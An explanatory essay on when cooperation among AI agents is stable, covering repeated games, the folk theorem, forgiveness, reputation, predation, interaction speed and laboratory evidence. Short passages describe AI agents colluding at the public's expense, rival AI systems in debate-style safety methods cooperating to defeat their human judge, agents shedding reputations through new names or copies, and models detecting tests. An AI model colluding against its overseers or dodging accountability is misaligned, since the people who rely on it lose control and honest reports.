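# When cooperation among powerful AI agents is stable: conditions, equilibria and speed

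## What does it mean for cooperation between AI agents to be stable?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by trading, bidding, negotiating or running a machine, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Agents with different goals can often all gain by cooperating, and their cooperation is stable when they have reason to keep it up. Such reasons are studied mostly in game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mathematicians and economists developed it with people, firms and states in mind, but AI agents now make such choices too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of agents that, by early 2025, were trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

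### Games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences, with a higher number for an outcome the player likes better. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose. In a game where all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is just an action or the probabilities of picking each action.

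The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first ran it as an experiment in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each tempted to inform on the other. In general terms, each of two agents can cooperate or defect. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets T (the "temptation"), and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). Mutual cooperation gives each agent R (the "reward") and mutual defection gives each P (the "punishment"). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. The usual ones are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with agent A's payoff first in each cell:

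| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only one in this table is mutual defection, where an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either agent gains 2 by defecting, and if only one agent cooperates, it gains 1 by defecting. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating lowers an agent's expected payoff whatever the other does.

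Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such change is possible. When agents' goals only partly overlap, Hammond and colleagues call any outcome off the frontier "conflict", so two agents that quietly defect on each other are in conflict by their definition. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, such as the one that gives 5 to one agent and 0 to the other.

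The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that talking first would not help, because nothing enforces a promise to cooperate, and an agent that believes its partner's promise can take the opportunity to defect. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. Moving one after the other does not help either. If the first agent cooperates, the second gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. The first agent foresees this and defects too.

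The Prisoner's Dilemma can also arise between unselfish agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. The outcome is worth 40,000 units to each fund if both give to the climate, and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. But if only one gives to the climate, the outcome is worth 20,000 to that fund and 50,000 to the other.

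Their other example is more worrying because the agents want almost the same thing. Two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and its payoff is the quality of the whole service plus a small bonus: 4 if it chose the lower quality, 2 if the two chose alike. At 7 and 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 6 + 4 = 10. At 6 and 6, each agent can gain by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0 and 0, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. The example shows that aligning each agent almost perfectly with human wishes does not guarantee a good joint result. It does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

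### Trust, and the choice between two good outcomes

Temptation is not the only obstacle to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997):

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
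| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, stag with stag and hare with hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, but each needs enough confidence that the other will do so. If A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* to A and the hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds the hare is the better bet, so game theorists call it risk-dominant. Osborne notes that a version of this game can model an arms race in which each country would rather that neither armed, but arms if it fears that the other will.

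In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together and disagree about which:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium, and both agents prefer it to going separately. Two merging firms with different computer systems face the same problem, since each wants the merged company to adopt its own system. If both agents hold out for their favourite, both get 0. In a third equilibrium, each picks at random, choosing its favourite two times in three. They then go to different concerts more than half the time, and each can expect only 2/3, less than the 1 it would get by giving way.

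Agents can fail in this way even when neither prefers one option over the other. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Each followed a good rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for general-purpose versions. More capable models might avoid the problem by talking to each other when there is time.

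In a cooperative equilibrium, agents realise joint gains and none can profit by deviating alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the phrase for the successful stag hunt. In a competitive equilibrium, as the term is used here, each agent pursues its own payoff and the joint gains go unrealised. Economists use the term differently, for a market in which prices balance supply and demand. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium of each kind, but the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, has only a competitive one. For this reason, some game theorists, including Ken Binmore, object that the Prisoner's Dilemma poses an unsolvable problem and is a poor model of cooperation. Agents with its payoffs will cooperate reliably only if something changes the game, such as the prospect of further rounds, the ability to read each other's code or an enforceable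 contract.

### Four senses of "stable"

Once such a change has made cooperation possible, calling that cooperation stable can mean at least four things. The least demanding is the Nash condition, which requires that no agent gains by deviating alone. The term "equilibrium" comes from physics, where it describes a system that stays at rest until something outside disturbs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* cautions that equilibria are tools for analysis, not predictions of what anyone will observe.

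A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would not carry out. Suppose a supplier's agent keeps its prices low only because the buyer's agent has threatened to shut down a warehouse they share, even though a shutdown would ruin the buyer. While prices stay low, the buyer's agent never has to act on the threat, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, and the Nash condition holds. But if prices did rise, the buyer would do better to pay them than to shut down the warehouse. Subgame perfection is a stricter condition that excludes such cases. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. It therefore allows only threats that the agent would want to carry out when the time came.

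Two strategies for repeated play, grim trigger and tit for tat, show the difference. An agent that plays grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two such agents are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they care enough about the future, because once the punishment has started, each expects the other to defect and can do no better than defect too. Two agents that play tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, are not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After one defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each a round. A patient victim would do better not to retaliate and to return to mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3 a round.

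Both conditions consider deviations by one agent at a time, but a group might still do better by breaking away together. Suppose three agents earn 12 as a team, any two could earn 9 without the third, and one alone earns nothing. An equal split gives each agent 4, so any pair gets 8 and could get 9 by leaving. No other split is stable either. To keep every pair from leaving, each of the three pairs would need at least 9, or 27 in all. But every agent belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 24. Cooperative game theory studies such coalitions, assuming that the members of a group have some way of enforcing their agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld mostly set it aside. This omission matters when there are many agents, since even ten can form over a thousand different groups.

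Cooperation is stable in a fourth sense if it resumes after an accident, such as an agent misreading a signal or making the wrong move by mistake. Tit for tat does badly here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when every move carries some fixed risk of error, however small, two tit-for-tat agents average the same long-run payoff as two agents that toss coins. With the usual payoffs, that is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 a round, instead of 3 for steady cooperation. Grim trigger's threats are believable, but it does even worse because a single error ends cooperation permanently.

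### How AI agents may differ from the players of classical theory

Game theorists have mostly assumed that players are distinct individuals with private thoughts, but AI agents may not fit that description. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies, so an agent may deal with a copy or near-copy of itself. It may not even know which copy it is, or whether it is acting in the world or in a simulation built to test it.

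Agents might also read one another's code, or run it beforehand to see what it would do. An agent could then respond to what its partner will do, whereas people have to rely on reputation or guesswork. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that this mutual transparency had no practical applications yet.

Speed may make cooperation more stable or less. An agent that detects a betrayal within milliseconds leaves the cheat little time to profit from it, but fast reactions can also spread a disturbance before any human steps in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played a major part, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time.

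New kinds of commitment can also either help or harm cooperation. An agent commits to something by making it impossible to go back, or by ensuring that going back carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe it. A program could commit to erasing confidential information after using it, whereas people cannot forget at will. Clifton adds that AI systems may be able to modify themselves or build successors, which would give them more ways to commit. But an agent that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", guaranteed a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. It was meant to deter attacks, but because it operated automatically, there was little chance to call off a mistaken launch.

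Differences in power may be larger among AI agents than among people, and may shift faster. An agent that expects to be far stronger next year has less reason to fear retaliation then, so its partner has a motive to act now. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared the growing power of Russia, which could not credibly promise restraint. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargains to grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more capable. A single dominant AI system would have no equal to fight, though Clifton doubts that comparing one strong actor with several is so simple.

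These arguments rest mostly on the nature of software, not on observations of powerful agents, and small experiments can't easily provide the missing evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives reasons to distrust a language model's good behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma: the game may have appeared in its training data, the model may respond more to the wording than to the payoffs, or it may detect that it is being tested. The foundation would rather measure traits that matter in many situations, such as how heavily an agent discounts the future or how easily others can exploit it.

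### Cooperation at other people's expense

The payoffs so far are only those of the players, and a Pareto improvement for them may be a loss for everybody else. Osborne describes two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns $1,000 if both charge the high price and $600 if both charge the low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns $1,200 and its rival loses $200. The payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but "cooperation" here means that customers pay more, so the public is better off if the firms defect.

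Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, and warn that pricing agents may learn to collude because it is profitable, even if no developer intends it. Some methods for keeping AI safe also depend on rivalry between systems, such as having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. These methods could fail if the rivals did better by cooperating.

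## When does the prospect of meeting again keep agents cooperating?

If an agent expects to meet the same partner again, it may lose more later by cheating now than it gains. Whether it does depends on the payoffs and on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent gives to the next round relative to this one. This factor combines the agent's patience with the chance that there is a next round. An agent that values the next round's payoff at 90% of today's, and sees an 80% chance of a next round, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

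### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose two agents both play grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. If neither ever defects, each gets R in every round. With later rounds discounted, that is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every round after that, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

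R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At exactly that value, cooperating forever and defecting are both worth 6 (defecting earns 5 now and a total of 1 from the later rounds). Agents can reach this threshold even if they expect to meet only a few times. If an agent cares about later rounds as much as the current one, a δ of 1/2 means that the game has a 50% chance of continuing after each round, so the two agents meet twice on average.

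No punishment is harsher than grim trigger, because an agent can always secure at least P in each round by defecting, and grim trigger holds it to P permanently. So if δ is below the threshold, no threat from the partner will keep a self-interested agent cooperating in every round.

### The folk theorem

Cooperation sustained by grim trigger is one case of a much more general result, the folk theorem. When players repeat the same game without a fixed end and see everything that happened before, any feasible and individually rational set of average payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them. They are individually rational, as the term is used here, if each player gets more than the lowest payoff to which the others could hold it. With three or more players, the usual proof also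 needs enough variety in the possible payoffs for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can hold an agent down to a payoff of P, which is 1 in the running example. Mutual cooperation at 3 each therefore qualifies, but so do some very unequal arrangements. If B cooperates in every round while A defects in every second one, A averages 4 and B only 1.5. If both agents would respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting forever, B does best to keep cooperating once δ is about 0.85 or more, because after a departure it would get only 1 a round.

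Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, so the folk theorem gives conditions under which cooperation is possible but does not establish whether it will happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole's complaint that the multiplicity of equilibria is "an embarrassment of riches". They also note that economists, including Tirole, have often dealt with this multiplicity by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal for them.

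### A stricter threshold

That assumption ignores doubt about the partner. An agent deciding whether to start by cooperating has to consider that the other might defect from the outset. Suppose each agent chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. At δ = 3/5, the discounted totals for the whole game are:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
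| **A always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt, in which playing grim trigger corresponds to hunting the stag. If A thinks B is equally likely to choose either strategy, A's expected payoff is (7.5 + 1.5)/2 = 4.5 from grim trigger and (6.5 + 2.5)/2 = 4.5 from always defecting. These payoffs are equal, so cooperation becomes risk-dominant at 3/5.

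The general formula comes from the same comparison. Grim trigger does at least as well against an evenly mixed partner if

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The two terms in δP cancel. Multiplying by 1 − δ then leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff to an agent that cooperates while the other defects. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived a stricter threshold of this kind from axioms and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment.

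In the running example, an agent should play grim trigger if it thinks the probability that its partner will do so is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 100% at δ = 1/2, 50% (the even-odds benchmark) at 3/5, 20% at 3/4 and about 6% at 9/10. Patience therefore matters even after cooperation has become an equilibrium, because it lets agents cooperate on weaker evidence about each other.

### What people do in the laboratory

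Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds on 266 students at New York University. The students played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. After each round a computer decided at random whether the game went on, and after each game it paired the students afresh. Each student played between 23 and 77 games under one combination of R and δ. The last two columns show how often they cooperated in the first round of a game:

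| R | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

With R at 40 and δ at 1/2, cooperation was an equilibrium, yet the students defected in the first round about four times in five. In the games where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31% early in the session to 22% after more than a hundred rounds. In the games where cooperation was risk-dominant, the first-round rate rose from 47% to 71%. Even so, with R at 48 and δ at 1/2, where both conditions hold comfortably, cooperation averaged only 39%.

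The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette supports this. It pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Two thirds of the choices came from papers that one or both of them had co-written, but the main results also held in other researchers' data. By the seventh game, people cooperated in the first round 56% of the time where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% where it was not. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, they cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once. Cooperation rates were high only when δ and the payoffs were so favourable that cooperating made sense even with little trust in the other player.

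These were students playing for modest sums, and AI agents may form expectations about each other differently, especially agents that learn by trial and error. But the gap between the two thresholds exists because an agent that is unsure of its partner's strategy has to weigh what it would lose if betrayed, and that applies to any agent, not only to humans.

### Why punish if both sides lose by it?

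Grim trigger's threat is subgame-perfect, so neither agent can gain by abandoning the punishment alone. But after a defection, both would gain by abandoning it together, since they would return to 3 a round instead of staying at 1. An agent that expects to persuade its partner to resume cooperating therefore has little to fear from defecting. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that such threats may be implausible when punishing one player also hurts the others, and that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a faulty step in one of the proofs and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.

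Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* proves that patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome, even when they can renegotiate, by using punishments that benefit the punisher. This refutes Farrell's earlier conjecture that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A simple version is a penance. If A defects, A must cooperate in the next round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. B gets 5 in the penance round and would get only 3 by waiving it, so B has no reason to renegotiate. By defecting, A gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, so it gains nothing if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. A must also be willing to serve the penance. If it refuses, it gets 1 instead of 0 now, but it must serve the penance in the next round and gets 0 instead of 3 then. A therefore accepts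 the penance if δ ≥ 1/3.

Renegotiation is therefore a serious objection to grim trigger, but not to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also doesn't explain the students' caution. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that in all five combinations where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, it was also renegotiation-proof under most definitions.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Strategies that punish cheating can also punish honest mistakes. Under tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, a single mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. The strategy became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The second drew 62 entries and had a δ of about 0.997, so its games were long. People use tit for tat too. In the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most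 of the play in 15 of 17 experimental treatments.

Generous tit for tat reduces the damage. It cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it usually retaliates but forgives with probability *q*. If *q* is too high, partners can exploit it. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately, but with probability 1 − *q* it suffers retaliation in the next round and gets 0 instead of 3. For very patient agents, defecting is therefore unprofitable as long as 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* can be as high as 1/3. If two agents both forgive at that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. When mistakes are rare, they earn close to the full 3 a round, compared with 2.25 under tit for tat.

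The right amount of forgiveness depends on the other players' strategies. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where more aggressive programs exploited its forgiveness and it came 24th.

### Larger groups

When two agents see a bad result, they can usually tell who caused it, but this is harder in a larger group. Suppose each agent means to cooperate but fails by accident in 5% of rounds, and the others can see only how many failed. A pair gets through about 90% of rounds without an accident, but a group of a hundred gets through fewer than 1%, so a group that size playing grim trigger would almost certainly collapse in the first round. Under a more tolerant rule, each agent can defect with little risk of detection. A hundred agents typically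 have about five accidents in a round, and often seven or eight, so a sixth failure is hardly evidence that anyone cheated. If the group does punish, by defecting together, most of those who suffer are innocent.

Seeing each agent's actions separately would solve this part of the problem. In an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cited by Dal Bó and Fréchette, people cooperated more when the signal about past play was more accurate. But in a large population, a cheat's victim may never meet the cheat again, so strangers have to do the punishing, and they need to know what happened. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) treats the scope for cooperation as depending on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use. AI agents may keep better records than people do, but those records help only if they stay linked to the agents whose actions they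 describe.

### A known last round

All of these results assume that the agents never know that they are playing their last round. If they do know, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, cooperating in the second-to-last round can't affect the future, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the first round, whether there are ten rounds or a thousand. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* presents this result as the Chainstore Paradox.

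In practice, people often cooperate early in games of fixed length and stop near the end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games with fixed and random endings but the same expected number of rounds, and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. But a later experiment in which groups paid into a common fund found no such difference in total contributions, though contributions fell more sharply at the end when the length was fixed.

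AI agents will often have known end dates, such as the expiry of a contract or the day an operator replaces one model with another. More capable agents may also carry backward induction further than people do. An operator can stop cooperation from unravelling by keeping the end date uncertain, or by having the successor inherit the old agent's record and obligations so that the relationship continues after the agent's last round. Cooperation can also survive a known end date if the last round has more than one equilibrium. If the agents finish with something like a Stag Hunt, each can credibly promise to hunt stag in that round if the other has behaved well and hare otherwise, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

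### Copies and new names

Punishment works only if it reaches the agent that defected. An AI agent may be able to come back under a new name or start a fresh copy without a history, which a person can't easily do. If others cooperate with strangers, such an agent can defect against every new partner and collect 5 each time.

One defence is to put newcomers on probation. Suppose established agents defect on any newcomer for its first *k* rounds, during which both get 1, and cooperate after that. An agent that cheats and changes its name gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the *k* rounds of probation. Cheating is unprofitable if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. One round is never enough if δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and as the probation gets longer, the minimum δ falls towards 1/2, the grim-trigger threshold. But honest newcomers also lose 2 in each round of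 probation. A deposit that an agent forfeits when it cheats would avoid this loss, but somebody has to hold the deposit and judge whether the agent cheated.

Copying can also support cooperation if the copies share a reputation. If each copy has its own, an operator can let one cheat, delete it and carry on with the rest. If the reputation belongs to the operator or the underlying model, a copy that cheats for a gain of 2 risks the future earnings of every other copy, and a thousand copies together stand to lose far more than one would.

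The closest experimental evidence comes from people who could not tell whom they were facing. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a study by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which cooperation grew with experience when people kept the same partner throughout a game, but not when they met random partners. The comparison is loose because those participants had no way to build a reputation, whereas an agent with many names is trying to escape one.

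### A partner that can end the game

In the folk theorem, a victim always survives to retaliate. A powerful agent might instead remove its partner, by bankrupting it, shutting it down or taking over its resources. Suppose two agents share 6 a round equally, and either can start a fight whose winner keeps all 6 from then on. An agent with a 60% chance of winning can expect 3.6 a round from fighting and 3 from cooperating. More patience multiplies the long-run value of both options equally, so it doesn't change that comparison and only makes losses from the fight itself matter less.

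Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, analysed a market in which firms can drive each other into bankruptcy and their financial strength varies randomly over time. He proved what he calls an anti-folk theorem. Under certain conditions, if the firms are patient enough, then in every Nash equilibrium a price war breaks out almost at once and continues until at most one firm survives.

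The proof depends on what each firm could get by waiting. If nobody fights, every firm will eventually be the strongest, and it can then start a price war with a good chance of winning. Let *a* be the highest that chance gets, M the profit of a lone survivor and C the most that *n* firms can earn together. Each firm can then get about *a*M by waiting. If *a*M > C/*n*, these amounts add up to more than C, so peace cannot last. The firm that is ahead today therefore attacks before it loses its advantage. A weak firm would promise it a larger share of future profits, but would have no reason to keep the promise after growing strong.

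One of Wiseman's historical examples is a price war over the steamboat route between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. The line run by Cornelius Vanderbilt at one point charged nothing and added a free dinner, and its poorer rival collapsed.

Several things can restore cooperation in this model. If the partners are worth more together than either is alone, the inequality may fail. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms serve opposite halves of a market and jointly earn twice what a single firm could, so a fight would not be justified unless victory was certain. AI agents with different skills or resources could be in the same position, unless the winner could copy what the loser was good at. The threat of new entrants can also help. A challenger might take on a lone survivor but not several established firms, so each firm has a reason to keep its rivals in business. Wiseman also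 finds that impatience can make peace easier to sustain, because the losses from a price war come first and the monopoly profits later. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different model, where the waste from conflict grew as the parties valued the future more.

The number of agents also matters. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, show that two very patient firms can generally sustain only outcomes in which neither could ruin the other without ruining itself. The restriction is looser with three firms, because if each expects cut-throat competition once only two remain, none gains by eliminating another.

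## Does faster interaction make cooperation more stable?

So far a round has had no particular length. Suppose now that it lasts Δ units of time, and that the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are rates, which the agents earn for as long as they keep acting in the same way. Neither agent can respond to the other until the next round. The discount factor for one round is then

δ = e^(−rΔ),

where r, the rate at which the future loses weight per unit of time, again combines impatience with the risk that the dealings end. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a day, and sees a 2% chance each day that the relationship ends, has an r of about 0.03 a day.

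In the running example, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2. Since δ = e^(−rΔ), this requires Δ ≤ 0.69/r, or 23 days for this agent. For cooperation to be risk-dominant, δ must be at least 3/5, which lowers the limit to 0.51/r, or 17 days.

Shorter rounds help stabilize cooperation because a defector gains only until its partner responds. With weekly rounds, this agent would gain about 13 in total by defecting on a partner that plays grim trigger, then lose about 54. With hourly rounds, it would gain 0.08 and then lose nearly 67.

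But only the product rΔ matters. If AI agents act a thousand times faster than people but also change partners a thousand times as often, δ stays the same. Δ also includes the time an agent needs to notice a defection, decide what to do and act. An agent that decides within a millisecond but learns what its partner did from a daily statement has a Δ of about a day.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in continuous time

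Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play Prisoner's Dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds each. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and saw the other's switches almost at once. In a second version, the minute consisted of eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each one. In a third, each player made a single choice. Players met a new partner at random for every game. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and being defected on paid 0, while the other two payoffs varied. The last three columns show the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once they had some experience:

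| Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In the continuous games, the median player responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds, so defecting nearly always gained less than a cent. Players who defected before the last ten seconds went back to cooperating on their own in 82% of cases. Further sessions divided the game into 2 to 60 subperiods. With two or four, cooperation never became established. Beyond that, it rose almost linearly as the subperiods got shorter, and with one-second subperiods it came close to the level in the continuous games.

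Most of these players cooperated until the last few seconds, even though they knew exactly when the game would end and strict backward induction says to defect from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain this by comparing the loss from defecting too late with the loss from defecting too early. Consider the game that gives 18 points for defecting on a cooperator and 4 for mutual defection, with a reaction time of a hundredth of a minute. A player who plans to cooperate to the end, and defects only in reply, gets at most (18 + 4 − 10) × 0.01 = 0.12 points less than the best possible response, no matter when the partner stops cooperating. A player who stops half a minute before the partner would have loses about 3 points out of 10. Waiting is therefore nearly the best choice against any partner. With eight subperiods, the possible loss from waiting rises to 1.5 points, and cooperation is much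 more fragile.

This explanation only works for players willing to give up 0.12 points. Software agents might instead pursue every fraction of a point, and cooperation between two such agents could still unravel backward from a known end date, however fast they react.

Speed also does little to reduce uncertainty about what the other players will do. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) ran continuous games for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game ended at random, after 60 seconds on average, which makes δ about 0.998 for each tenth of a second. They chose the payoffs so that the minimum δ for cooperation was the same for every group size and far below 0.998. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, and it fell sharply when players could choose intermediate degrees of cooperation. These intermediate choices tended to escalate conflict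 instead of letting trust build gradually. They also cite an earlier two-player experiment in which continuous games with a known ending produced more cooperation than those with a random one, whereas Dal Bó found the reverse with separate rounds.

### False alarms

In these experiments, players saw exactly what their partners did. Agents that see only noisy signs of each other's behaviour can do worse when they interact faster. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) compared the effects of a lower interest rate (r), shorter rounds and faster reporting of what happened. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shorter rounds and faster reporting always make it harder when r is small.

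The reason is the cost of punishing innocent agents. Suppose two agents see only a shared signal of how their joint work is going, and both defect for a while after a bad one. Let *p* be the chance of a bad signal in a round when both cooperate, and L*p* the chance when one of them cheats. Cheating gains 2 and raises the chance of punishment by (L − 1)*p*, so the punishment deters it only if it costs the cheat at least 2/((L − 1)*p*). But honest agents also suffer that punishment with probability *p*, which costs them 2/(L − 1) a round on average. The most they can earn is therefore

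3 − 2/(L − 1),

which is better than mutual defection only if L is above 2. In other words, the bad signal has to be more than twice as likely under cheating as under cooperation. Patience makes severe punishments possible, but it can't make a weak signal more informative.

The effect of shorter rounds depends on what the signals reveal. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that limited cooperation is possible even in very short rounds when the signals indicate cheating, but can be impossible when they indicate good behaviour.

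Suppose the signal of cheating is an alarm that goes off about once in 100 hours when both agents cooperate and once in 10 hours when one cheats. An alarm is about ten times as likely under cheating whether a round lasts a minute or a second, so L stays near 10 and patient agents can average about 2.8. They would do better still with longer rounds, because several alarms in one round are stronger evidence than one.

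Suppose the agents see only successes, which come about once an hour if both cooperate and once every two hours if one cheats. The only sign of cheating is then a round without a success. In a one-minute round, that happens 98.3% of the time if both cooperate and 99.2% if one cheats, so L is about 1.008. Any punishment severe enough to deter cheating would lower honest agents' payoffs by about 240 a round, far more than the 2 they can gain from cooperating. If each round lasts four hours, the agents see no success 1.8% of the time if both cooperate and 13.5% if one cheats. L rises to 7.4, and patient agents can average about 2.7 a round.

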